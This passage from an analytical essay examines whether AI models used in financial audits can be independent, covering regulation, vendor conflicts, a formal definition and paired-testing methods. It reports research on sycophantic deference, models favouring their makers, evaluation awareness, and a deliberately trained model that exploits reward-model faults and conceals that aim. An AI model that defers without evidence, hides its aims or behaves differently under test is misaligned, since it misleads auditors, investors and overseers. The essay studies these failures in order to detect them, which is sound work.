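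McKenna does not believe this. She says regulators tighten independence rules after each scandal and later relax them, citing some new business model that supposedly changes everything. She points out that Hohl and the chairs of the PCAOB and the board that sets US accounting standards are all former EY partners. She also thinks the large firms want to be free to sell more tax services to audit clients, and that AI is a convenient justification.

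The three officials' shared former employer gives reason for scrutiny but does not show what they intend. She has stronger evidence in Hohl's own statements, which leave more room for change than his denial suggests. In May he told reporters that the SEC would consider revising its rules over the following year, and that the PCAOB should rescind its separate ones. The Wall Street Journal noted that this could affect the PCAOB's 2005 ban on tax services for which an audit client pays according to the result. However, the SEC's Rule 2-01 also covers such contingent fees, so rescinding the PCAOB's rules would not remove every restriction.

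The argument about choice also has a weakness, because firms decide whether to form alliances and so are partly responsible for a shortage of eligible auditors. They have a financial reason to prefer the alliance. The Wall Street Journal article on KPMG's deal with Anthropic, which The Dig quotes, reported that KPMG's tax and legal revenue grew by nearly 8% in 2025 to $9.3 billion, compared with 6% for audit. If the SEC relaxed the rule whenever firms had formed too many alliances, firms would have little reason to limit them.

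The review has so far produced more statements than changes:

- **The SEC's questions and answers.** The staff last updated them in June 2019, and that version was still in place in February 2026. In June, Hohl said that he had asked the staff to publish answers to questions that companies and firms had raised privately over the previous six years. Such answers are staff views, not rules.
- **The SEC's rule.** Hohl said in June that the SEC was "in listening mode" on AI and private equity.
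- **The PCAOB's rules.** The PCAOB adopted the AICPA's standards as a temporary measure when it began work in 2003. Hohl said in May that some of them conflict with newer SEC rules, and he expected the PCAOB to act later in the year.
- **The AICPA's code.** The AICPA's own review was still open in August.

New answers from the staff need not weaken the independence rules. Firms could use guidance on the fourth arrangement with Vela, for example on when a model inside a partner's product makes an indirect relationship material and how often they must check. An answer that let a firm earn commission on an audit client's models, or treated a reseller as an ordinary consumer, would support McKenna's view. Hohl has not publicly proposed either change. In KPMG's *Q&A with Kurt Hohl, SEC chief accountant*, he told audit committee members in March that keeping the rules fit for purpose was particularly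 relevant when firms build AI into the audit itself.

### The firm's contract and the model's judgment

The rule on business relationships doesn't measure whether a model judges its maker fairly. A firm that had a sales alliance with Vela would break the rule even if it audited Vela entirely by hand. Paragraph (c)(3) would let a firm buy Vela's model as an ordinary consumer, but the model might still favour Vela when the firm used it in Vela's audit.

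The second case is a reasonable worry because some models favour their maker, although the experiments that found this did not use company accounts. Even a slight preference could matter in many parts of an AI vendor's accounts. Hohl said in March that data centre leases and power purchase contracts raise new questions that do not fit neatly into current accounting guidance.

A firm could avoid the problem by auditing Vela with another vendor's model. That vendor competes with Vela, so the firm should also check that the competitor's model is not unusually harsh on Vela. Switching would also help because a vendor that runs its own model may be able to see what customers send to it. If Vela learned which sales contracts the auditor had chosen to test, its managers could prepare convincing papers for those and neglect the rest. The firm could instead forbid such access by contract, or run Vela's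 model on servers that Vela does not control.

Under the SEC's general standard, the choice of model could matter even if its answers were accurate. A reasonable investor might accept that Vela's auditor uses Vela's model to translate documents or check arithmetic, but would have more reason for doubt if the auditor had relied on the model to conclude that a disputed $200 million of Vela's revenue belonged in the current year, especially if nobody had repeated the work without it.

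The problem also extends to companies that depend on an AI vendor. In November 2025, OpenAI accounted for roughly two-thirds of the unfulfilled contracts at the software company Oracle and two-fifths of those at CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, according to Slashdot's summary. Their auditors may have to judge whether OpenAI can pay, just as the wholesaler's auditor has to judge whether a late-paying customer will. If they ask an OpenAI model, paragraph (c)(3) does not normally apply, because OpenAI is the client's customer, not the client.

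## What would independence mean for a model?

When an auditor asks an OpenAI model whether OpenAI can pay its suppliers, no existing rule settles whether the model is independent enough to answer. The rules define independence only for people and firms. Anyone extending the idea to AI must first decide whether only a person or firm can be independent, or whether a model that judges in the right way can be, or the whole arrangement in which a model works.

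### A person, a model or an arrangement?

Regulators mostly treat the model as a tool. The FRC's press notice *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls AI "a powerful tool" and the human auditor "always accountable". The Consultative Committee of Accountancy Bodies (CCAB), which represents five professional bodies in the UK and Ireland, applied this view to its own work. Several AI tools produced drafts of its *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026). Members of its ethics group then combined and refined the drafts, and CCAB accepted full responsibility for the result.

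A good argument for the instrument view is that a model faces no personal consequences. Under IESBA's code, integrity includes the strength of character to stand one's ground despite such consequences, and no regulator can fine a model or take away its licence. If the law recognised models as independent, a firm could blame the model when an audit failed.

But making a partner responsible for the opinion does not help the partner decide whether to trust a figure. An honest partner who relies on a model that favours the client will sign an opinion that does too. The FRC's guidance divides the risks of AI tools into deficient output, misuse of sound output, and methods that breach auditing standards. An estimate that shifts with the partner's opinion could count as deficient output, but none of these categories prompts a firm to ask who benefits. The word "instrument" also fits models less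 well as they take on more of the work. In *Ethics is not the constraint on AI assurance. It is the foundation*, IESBA director Peres Jorge (2026) told an accounting congress in May that AI is "no longer supporting tasks" but running core processes.

On a behavioural view, a model is independent if its judgments depend on the evidence and not on who benefits from them. This is close to IESBA's idea of independence of mind. A firm can also test for it more easily in a model than in a human auditor, because the model can repeat roughly the same audit for a different payer without remembering the first.

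However, an impartial model can still be part of a biased process. Suppose a model's estimate of the wholesaler's allowance is equally likely to be £1.5 million, £1.7 million or £1.9 million, whoever asks, so that it averages £1.7 million. A partner who asks three times and files the lowest answer will file £1.5 million in 19 cases out of 27, and about £1.57 million on average, which favours the client.

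Krishnan's post on Strange Loop Canon therefore attributes independence to the system around the model, including what information the model receives and when it may change its verdict. The best evidence for this view comes from Krishnan's experiment, in which a reminder to stay independent made wrongful changes of verdict much less common without any change to the model. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI safety in general. It relies on monitoring, incentives and sanctions around AI systems rather than on their training. IESBA's staff have moved partway in this direction. Their latest guidance, according to ICAEW's *Seven ways technology can challenge ethics* (2026), advises accountants to consider how tools interact within wider systems. IESBA (2026) announced in July that its next publication on technology would address AI.

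Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, turn the arrangement view into a grade. They score an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three matters:

- who controls and pays the auditor
- how many technical components, such as the underlying model, the auditor shares with what it audits
- how hard it would be for anyone to alter the evidence unnoticed

The overall grade is the lowest score, because one weak point is enough to spoil an audit. An auditor appointed by a regulator scores 3 for control, but its overall grade is 0 if it uses the audited company's own model. An ordinary company audit cannot score above 2, because the client pays the auditor.

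This approach can overlook large differences between models. In Wang's experiment, every model had the same role, documents and messages, but the partner's "too high" swayed Claude Sonnet 5.5 in most trials and never swayed GPT-6 Astra. The arrangement therefore cannot explain the difference. The grade also depends on where someone draws the lines between levels. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that splitting one level in two could change a grade even if the audit stayed the same.

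The behavioural view is the easiest of these to turn into something a firm can measure. The same conditions can apply to both the model's first answer and the figure the firm files, which would expose a partner who keeps the lowest of three estimates. As the instrument view holds, a person must still answer for that figure.

### Two conditions

The definition proposed here has not been adopted by any regulator. Let J be a judgment, such as an estimate of the allowance. Let E be the evidence, meaning everything that bears on the correct answer. Let Z be the facts about who pays, who asks and who made the model that don't bear on the correct answer. P(J | E, Z) is the probability of each possible judgment, given that evidence and those facts. The definition uses probabilities because a model can give different answers to the same question.

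**Invariance** requires that changing Z alone makes no difference:

P(J | E, Z) = P(J | E, Z′), for any two sets of such facts Z and Z′

Suppose a firm runs the same file through a model 200 times, and half of the runs mention that the wholesaler is the firm's largest client. If the model accepts the managers' figure of £1.1 million in 30% of the runs that mention this and 10% of the runs that don't, it violates invariance, even though it usually rejects the figure. Invariance concerns what would happen if only Z changed. Past audits may not reveal this, since a model might approve large clients' estimates more often because those clients keep better records.

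**Responsiveness** requires the judgment to change in the right direction when the evidence changes in a way that matters. If February's bank receipts show that the late-paying customer has paid its £1.5 million, the estimated allowance should fall. A signed financing agreement should also reduce it, but by less, because the customer could still fail to pay.

Both conditions are necessary. A model that answers "£1.7 million" to every question about the wholesaler satisfies invariance, since neither the partner nor the client can influence its answer, but it is useless because the bank receipts can't change that answer either.

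Real models show a milder form of this problem. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that contradicted the model's own answer and was true half of the time. When the claim came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. This is weak evidence that Opus is more independent, because it also resisted trustworthy sources. When an expert or a textbook made the claim, Opus adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet. Instructions to resist users also made models less likely to follow good sources.

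Training a model to resist unsupported objections can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained small open models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, this reduced unjustified changes in a Llama model by 33 percentage points, but it also made the model 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given real evidence. Training for both resistance to unsupported objections and responsiveness to evidence reduced the conflict but did not eliminate it. The conflict is not inevitable, since training only for resistance improved the same model on both measures when the questions were about obscure people and things.

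### An example: Claude Sonnet 5.5

Wang's experiment gives a rough measure of both conditions, though it was not a test of this definition. On Wang's scale, 0 is management's figure and 100 is the audit team's. Sonnet's first estimate averaged 90 when it had only management's explanation and 46 when it also had three supporting documents, so the documents moved its estimate 44 points toward management's figure.

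On average, Sonnet lowered its estimate by 20 points when the partner said "too high" and raised it by 30 when the partner said "too low", leaving a gap of about 51 points (the figures are rounded). If the partner's bare opinion belongs in Z, invariance would require that gap to be zero.

For the wholesaler, each point is worth £6,000, so the signed agreement, the schedule of later events and the approval memo would together change the allowance by £264,000. One remark from the partner would change it by about £150,000, more than half as much.

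| Model | Effect of the documents (points) | Gap after the partner's opposite remarks (points) | Average effect of one remark, compared with the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 8 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 13 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20 | 23 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44 | 51 | 58% |
| Gemma 4, reasoning | 58 | 136 | 118% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 63 | 313% |

The partner and the documents each influenced Luna less than half as much as they influenced Sonnet, so the partner's opinion carried the same weight relative to evidence in both models. Looking only at the partner's influence would make Luna seem considerably more independent than Sonnet.

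The percentages in the last column have no natural pass mark, because more convincing documents would have lowered them. The models also had the documents from the start, whereas the partner objected after the models had given an estimate, and this may have affected how far they moved. A larger response to documents is not always better, since the cases have no correct answer and Astra may have trusted the documents too much.

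The result also depends on who objects. Sonnet ignored the same remarks when they came from the client's finance chief, so it satisfied invariance for the finance chief but not for the partner. A vendor that calls its model independent should specify which people and interests the claim covers.

### A model that favours every client

Suppose a model sets every client's allowance £200,000 below what the evidence supports. It puts the wholesaler's allowance at £1.5 million instead of £1.7 million. When new evidence reduces the correct figure to £1.1 million, the model lowers its figure to £0.9 million. The model satisfies both conditions, because it treats all clients alike and responds properly to evidence, but it still understates every allowance.

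The fish merchant's thermometer has the same fault, since it reads too cold for anybody's cod but still responds when the fish gets warmer.

The definition therefore needs a third condition, **no standing bias**. If B is the figure the evidence best supports, J − B should average close to zero over many cases. IESBA's code makes a similar distinction by listing bias separately from conflicts of interest and undue influence among the things that can compromise objectivity.

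This condition matters most for the vendor. A tester can change the vendor's name in a prompt, but cannot repeat the audit as if a company with different interests had made the same model, because that company's training would have produced a different model. If the vendor's training has made the model lenient towards everyone, the tester can detect this only by comparing the model's judgments with the right answers. Wang's cases have no right answers, so the results cannot reveal such a bias.

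A model's average error can also hide a violation of invariance. Suppose a model sets allowances £200,000 too low for large clients and £200,000 too high for the same number of small ones. Its average error is zero, but it violates invariance if the client's size has no bearing on the correct figure.

### A client with a history of fraud

An invariant model can still use some of what it knows about the client. Suppose two wholesalers each produce a signed financing agreement for a customer that owes £1.5 million. The customer has a 90% chance of paying in full if the agreement is genuine, but only a 20% chance if it is forged, and otherwise pays nothing. An auditor might reasonably expect 1% of such agreements to be forged at an ordinary company, but 20% at a company whose managers have forged documents before.

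The chance of payment is then about 89% at the first wholesaler, with an expected loss of about £160,000, and 76% at the second, with an expected loss of about £360,000. The same document justifies an allowance £200,000 larger at the second wholesaler, so its managers' past fraud belongs in E.

An independent model may consider a fact that changes what the correct answer is likely to be, but not one that only changes who would welcome a particular answer. If managers earn a bonus for high profits, they would welcome a small allowance for bad debts, but the bonus is also a reason to give their explanation less weight, so the model may consider it. The model should not consider the audit firm's own fee, because the fee isn't evidence of whether a late-paying customer will pay.

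Models seem able to treat a source's reliability as evidence. Shapira and colleagues told models what percentage of the time a source had been right, and the models followed the source more often when the percentage was higher. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. This is encouraging, but a client can make its documents look more reliable than they are.

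### A partner with a reason

The engagement partner may have a good reason to call an estimate too high. A partner who has seen the customer's payment arrive can give the model the bank record, which is part of E. An unexplained opinion is harder to classify because experienced partners are often right, so even a bare "too high" carries some information.

Shapira and colleagues told models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in another that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief influenced the answers by a similar amount in both. The models apparently gave the user's claim too much weight as evidence and were not just tailoring answers to please the user.

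There are still two reasons to place a partner's unexplained opinion in Z. First, an inspector can check a reason but not a bare opinion. Second, if the opinion influences the model's estimate, the firm counts it twice. Suppose the model estimates £1.7 million and the partner thinks £1.1 million is right. Averaging the two gives £1.4 million. But if the model first moves halfway towards the partner, to £1.4 million, and the partner then averages the two figures, the result is £1.25 million. The partner's opinion accounts for three-quarters of that result, although the file appears to show a compromise between two separate judgments.

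Wang makes a similar distinction based on auditing standards. A partner's review comment is a legitimate input because the partner supervises the work, but it is not evidence about the balance. The model should therefore check its calculation or ask for the reason, but it should not change its figure merely because the partner disagrees.

The partner might also offer an argument without new facts, such as that the model has applied the wrong loss rate to a debt. Krishnan considers a strict rule for such disputes, under which an auditor that has objected that a requirement lacks support may approve the decision only if new evidence meets the requirement, or if the auditor withdraws it and explains why. Krishnan points out that this rule would defeat many of the benefits of an AI auditor, because someone would have to foresee every situation, and people often change their minds for good reasons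 without learning new facts.

E should therefore include arguments that another person can check. Whether such an argument is sound does not depend on who makes it, but its effect on a model sometimes does. Ma and colleagues gave models worked solutions to math problems the models had answered incorrectly. A small Gemma model corrected its answer 76% of the time when the solution came as a reference note, but 52% of the time when the user presented it as a personal opinion.

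Including arguments makes the definition harder to apply, because someone has to decide whether an argument is sound before deciding whether it should have influenced the model, and its soundness may be the point in dispute. A test designer can settle this in advance, but in a live audit the partner and an inspector may reasonably disagree.

### What would make a model look independent?

A model could satisfy all three conditions and still not look independent. If Vela's auditor used Vela's own model to check disputed revenue, for example, investors could see who made the model but not how it reached its judgment.

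A reasonable and informed outsider would need at least the following information:

| Subject | What the outsider would need to know | Who can disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whose preferences shaped the model's answers, and which biases the vendor has found | The vendor |
| Tuning | Which clients' files and replies the firm used, and what standing instructions it wrote | The firm |
| Payment | What the vendor, firm and client pay one another, including commissions, and whether any owns shares in another | All three |
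| Reliance | Which judgments the model made or influenced | The firm |
| Responsibility | Who could have rejected the model's judgment and answers for the result | The firm |

CCAB's draft covers part of this list. It urges accountants to press vendors for model cards, which are short documents that describe a model's risks and biases. It also urges accountants to be open about their prompts and how far they rely on the output. The draft mentions making information accessible to stakeholders, but its practical advice is to tell clients about AI use in the engagement letter. Investors, who most need to trust the audit, do not normally see that letter.

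Ghanem and Al-Bander would also have auditors map who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each system, so that an outsider could check the map against contracts and payment records. On their principle that "unknown is not independent", an audit can score no more than 1 out of 3 for technical separation if anyone withholds details of the models involved. This limit gives vendors a reason to disclose more, though a small firm may have too little bargaining power to obtain the details. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests public registers of the affiliations and financial stakes of people who audit AI companies. A similar register for audit models could list each model's vendor and the vendor's ties to firms and their clients.

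Some of this information should stay confidential. If the wholesaler's managers learn that the model reports only differences above £1 million, they know how much they can understate the allowance without triggering a report. The firm could give such settings to its regulator in confidence and publish the information about payments and ownership. Disclosing a conflict also does not remove it. Investors who learn that the firm earns a commission on the vendor's sales may rightly trust the audit less.

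Ghanem and Al-Bander also insist that a named person, never an AI system, issues the opinion and has the authority to withhold it. To use that authority well, the partner also needs time to examine the model's work and some other basis for judging it, such as a separate expectation for the allowance. If a partner has approved all 500 of a model's estimates, the model may be excellent, but an outsider cannot tell that partner from one who never read them.

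## How could a model's independence be tested and protected?

A partner who has approved 500 of a model's estimates needs some reason to believe the model would have given anyone else the same figures. A firm can look for evidence with a paired test, in which it gives the model the same file twice, changes only who objects or pays, and compares the answers. Wang's experiment used this method, but to compare models, not to approve one for use.

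### Running a paired test

A firm that wanted to test a model on bad-debt allowances could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose many different cases.** Closed audits are useful because the firm knows what the customers eventually paid, so it can also check whether the model is too lenient towards every client. Some clients in the set should want a smaller allowance and others a larger one, since several models resisted only one of these requests.
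2. **Fix the model and the evidence.** Every run uses the same model version, reasoning setting, system prompt and documents.
3. **Record a first estimate.** The firm copies the conversation at this point, so that every challenger disputes the same answer.
4. **Change one detail.** Wang used a single message with one gap for the challenger's role and another for "high" or "low". To test the effect of money, the firm could change a line in the file about who pays its fee.
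5. **Add two comparisons.** A neutral request to confirm the estimate measures how far answers drift without a challenge. A message with real evidence, such as a bank receipt, checks that the model still corrects its estimate when it should.
6. **Compare the answers case by case.** The firm should decide beforehand how large a difference it will tolerate.
7. **Repeat the test after every update.**

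Suppose a firm has 300 cases in which the managers' allowance is too low. It runs each case through the model twice, once with a note that the client is the firm's largest and once with a note that it is the smallest.

| | Accepts the figure for the smallest client | Rejects it for the smallest client |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts it for the largest client** | 40 cases | 24 cases |
| **Rejects it for the largest client** | 6 cases | 230 cases |

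In 270 cases the verdict was the same both times. In the other 30, the model was more lenient with the largest client 24 times and with the smallest 6 times. If the client's size made no difference, each of those 30 cases would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one test in 700. The firm would have good evidence of favouritism, even though the model rejected most of the bad figures for both clients.

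It can be hard to know when to repeat the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that providers have given outside evaluators weaker models at busy times without telling them. It recommends that audit findings expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold, and mentions a tool that checks whether a model's "fingerprint" has changed. A firm could run a few standard cases every day and repeat the whole test if the answers shifted.

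A test of independence would first have to measure how much a model's answers vary when the messages stay the same. When Wang sent the same messages to Claude Haiku 5.5 twice, through two different interfaces, the share of estimates Haiku changed was 8 percentage points higher the second time. Opus and Sonnet gave similar results in both runs.

### How much does a clean result prove?

A model that never yields to pressure in a test may still do so occasionally in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A firm that sees no failures in 300 independent trials can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For 72 trials, the limit is about 4%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials closely approximates this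 limit.

Even 1% could matter. A firm with 2,000 disputed estimates a year might have 20 failures.

The calculation requires independent trials, and repeated runs of one case are not independent. Suppose a model always gives way in the 5% of disputes that involve a newly refinanced customer, and never in any others. Six cases chosen at random would include no such dispute about 74% of the time, and running each case a thousand times would not reveal the problem. With 72 cases chosen at random, the firm would miss it about 2.5% of the time.

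Wang's results show why this matters. GPT-6 Astra never changed its estimate in 72 trials when the client's finance chief objected, but those trials used only six cases, with 12 runs of each. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials such a test is worth with this formula:

independent trials = total runs ÷ (1 + (runs per case − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if the result of one run of a case doesn't help predict the result of the next, and 1 if every run of a case has the same result.

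| Correlation between runs of a case | Independent trials that 72 runs are worth | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

The firm can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so it has to assume a value. The 2% limit that Wang reports for seven settings combined has the same weakness. It is good evidence about those six cases but much weaker evidence about disputes in general. A firm should spend its budget on new cases before paying for more runs of old ones.

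### Models that recognise a test

A paired test is also reliable only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in an audit. Some models can detect when someone is evaluating them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness among the main limits of testing finished models from outside. A model that recognises a test might treat the partner and the finance chief alike only during the test, so the firm learns more from a failure than from a pass.

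Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes how Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, tested this kind of awareness by giving models the same tasks but changing the identity of the user. The differences were small on average, but with employees of AI companies, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the user, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do. A model might similarly become stricter when it takes the user for an audit inspector, and its written reasoning might not show why.

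Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect scrutiny. Steinhardt replied that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. An audit firm could do both by running prepared cases before adopting a model, then rerunning copies of some real disputes from its audits with a different challenger. The copies would be hard to recognise as tests because almost everything in them is real.

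The firm should also keep its test cases from the vendor. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that AI companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluators' test data. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is already hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game published tests.

### Searching for a hidden aim

Training can give a model an aim that ordinary questions do not reveal. In 2025, Anthropic researchers created such a model to see whether other people could discover its aim (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They first trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed faults in reward models, the systems that score answers during preference training. According to one document, reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even where it does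 not belong.

The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these faults. It also began to exploit the other five, and new ones described in a prompt. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever it expected a reward model to score highly. Further training taught it to conceal this aim when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the model and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams discovered the aim by finding the small set of documents about reward models. To find them, some used a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret, and some tricked the model into revealing information. The fastest team used the first technique, although Marks and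 colleagues found that a simpler search of the training data would also have worked.

An audit firm is usually in the fourth team's position, because vendors rarely share their training data. The comparison is rough, though, because only four teams took part and they differed in size and experience. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal its aim, which may be unrealistic, and the documents about reward models may have made the search too easy for the other three teams. If a model's tendency to please comes from thousands of small preferences among the people who rated its answers, no single document will describe it, and even a team with the training data could miss it.

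A paired test can detect the effects of a model's aim without identifying the aim, but only if the test includes a situation in which the aim changes the model's behaviour. For example, a model trained to favour companies that use its vendor's products would pass a test in which no client used them.

### Protections, tried and untried

**Revising only on new evidence.** Wang proposes testing an instruction that tells the model to respond to any unsupported challenge by asking for evidence and keeping its estimate unchanged. Wang does not claim that this works. In the closest thing to a trial, Krishnan's reminder to stay independent reduced wrongful approvals but did not eliminate them. A firm using such an instruction would have to check that its model still accepted real evidence.

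The firm could enforce the same rule in software. The system would lock the model's estimate until someone attached a document or a written argument, then keep both the old and new figures. This would restrain even a model that always defers to partners. But software can't easily check whether an attachment is relevant, so a partner could unlock the estimate by attaching last year's credit policy.

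A model's final explanation usually omits the remark that changed its answer, so Wang also recommends keeping the whole exchange, including every challenge and override. An inspector could count how often estimates changed after a message that contained no evidence. If the log covered abandoned conversations, the inspector could also see when a partner had asked three times and filed the lowest answer. The log cannot record what a finance director says to a partner on the phone, and Wang did not test whether logging changes how partners behave.

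Reviewers could check whether an allowance is too high as well as whether it is too low. If they ask only whether it is too low, models such as Astra and Opus will tend to raise it, and the firm may demand corrections that the evidence does not support. The FRC lists review by another AI agent as a possible protection, but Wang warns that two agents may agree because one has deferred to the other. The firm could have each agent record its estimate before it sees the other's.

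To keep the client from controlling the model's settings, the firm would write its own standing instructions, check the client's answers before using them to retrain alerts, and leave commercial facts such as its fee out of the model's prompt. Some experimental evidence supports leaving out commercial facts, since the AI agents that Betley and colleagues tested stopped favouring certain names when they loaded only the questions and answers. The client could still influence the model through the documents it supplies.

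**Sending disputed judgments to a model.** Wang suggests that a model could protect human auditors where their independence is weakest. If the wholesaler's finance director was likely to fight over the allowance, or had hinted at a job for the auditor, a model would estimate the allowance and a person would still decide. Several models in the experiment would suit this role, since they resisted the finance director and identified the job hint as a threat to independence.

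This is a reasonable use of what those models do well, but it is still a proposal. The evidence for it covers only objections made without arguments, and a client that learned of the practice would prepare better documents. The partner could also undo the benefit with a single remark to a model such as Sonnet. The firm would do best to file the model's estimate before the partner or the client could respond.

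### Who should pay for the test?

A vendor that chooses and pays the tester of its own model has the same reason to prefer a lenient tester as the polluting plants in Gujarat had to prefer lenient auditors. The reform that made those auditors more truthful combined central payment, random assignment and random rechecks, so regulators cannot tell from its success which of these they could leave out.

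| Reform | How it could work for audit models | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funds | Audit firms or vendors pay a levy into a fund, which pays the testers | A vendor that still chooses its tester can pick a lenient one |
| Assignment by a third party | A regulator picks the tester, at random if several are qualified | A tester may soften its findings to keep the vendor's cooperation |
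| Random rechecks | A second tester repeats a random share of the work | The second tester needs someone independent to choose and pay it |

Testing need not cost much. If firms in one country earned £5 billion a year from audits, a 0.1% levy would raise £5 million for testing.

Random rechecks would be the easiest to start because a firm can recheck its own estimates without changing who pays whom. Suppose it rechecks 100 of the 2,000 estimates that its model influenced in a year. A random sample would almost certainly include some cases where the model had wrongly given way if that happened in 10% of the estimates, but it would miss them all 36% of the time if the rate were 1%. For bad debts, the firm can also wait a year and compare each allowance with what customers paid.

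*Frontier AI Auditing* considers a wider range of payers for outside audits of AI companies' safety, including insurers, regulators and business customers. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The paper finds little evidence on how well these payment arrangements work and recommends research instead of choosing one. It does recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. It also recommends a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have a stake in how AI auditing develops.

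### How AI companies arranged it in 2026

Within months of that paper, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to examine its models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, while acknowledging that pooled or government money would be better. Neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

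The SEC's independence rules don't apply, because Accenture is not auditing Anthropic's accounts. If they did, buying Claude Code on ordinary terms would probably be acceptable, but a joint investment of this size would look much more like a prohibited business relationship. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other customers, so it may meet that standard, but it has a lot to lose if the relationship ends.

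Anthropic made a different arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It then publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

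That is some evidence of independence, though a single case can't show what a paid evaluator would have written. Anthropic also controlled much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it included information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and explain which evidence was missing, but readers could not check its reasoning.

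OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and a fourth organisation, Goodfire, in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms:

- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access.
- OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information from the report.
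- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

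Evaluators who refuse a fee still need the company's permission to examine its next model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this can discourage unwelcome findings. Working in the same office could add a familiarity threat. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, described it to Krywko as "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A regulator that assigned evaluators and guaranteed their access would address the need for company permission, and rotating evaluators regularly might reduce the familiarity threat.

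No such system exists yet. In September, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for independent assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest, though Desai's company sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter standards.

The evaluators have announced work on dangers such as deception and sabotage, but not on whether a model lowers a bad-debt allowance to please an audit partner. A regulator could ask vendors to have the evaluators also run paired tests on audit judgments. Evaluators inside a vendor may see some of the training data that audit firms cannot obtain. But they would test the vendor's general model, so a firm that had fine-tuned it on the wholesaler's old files would still have to test its own version.
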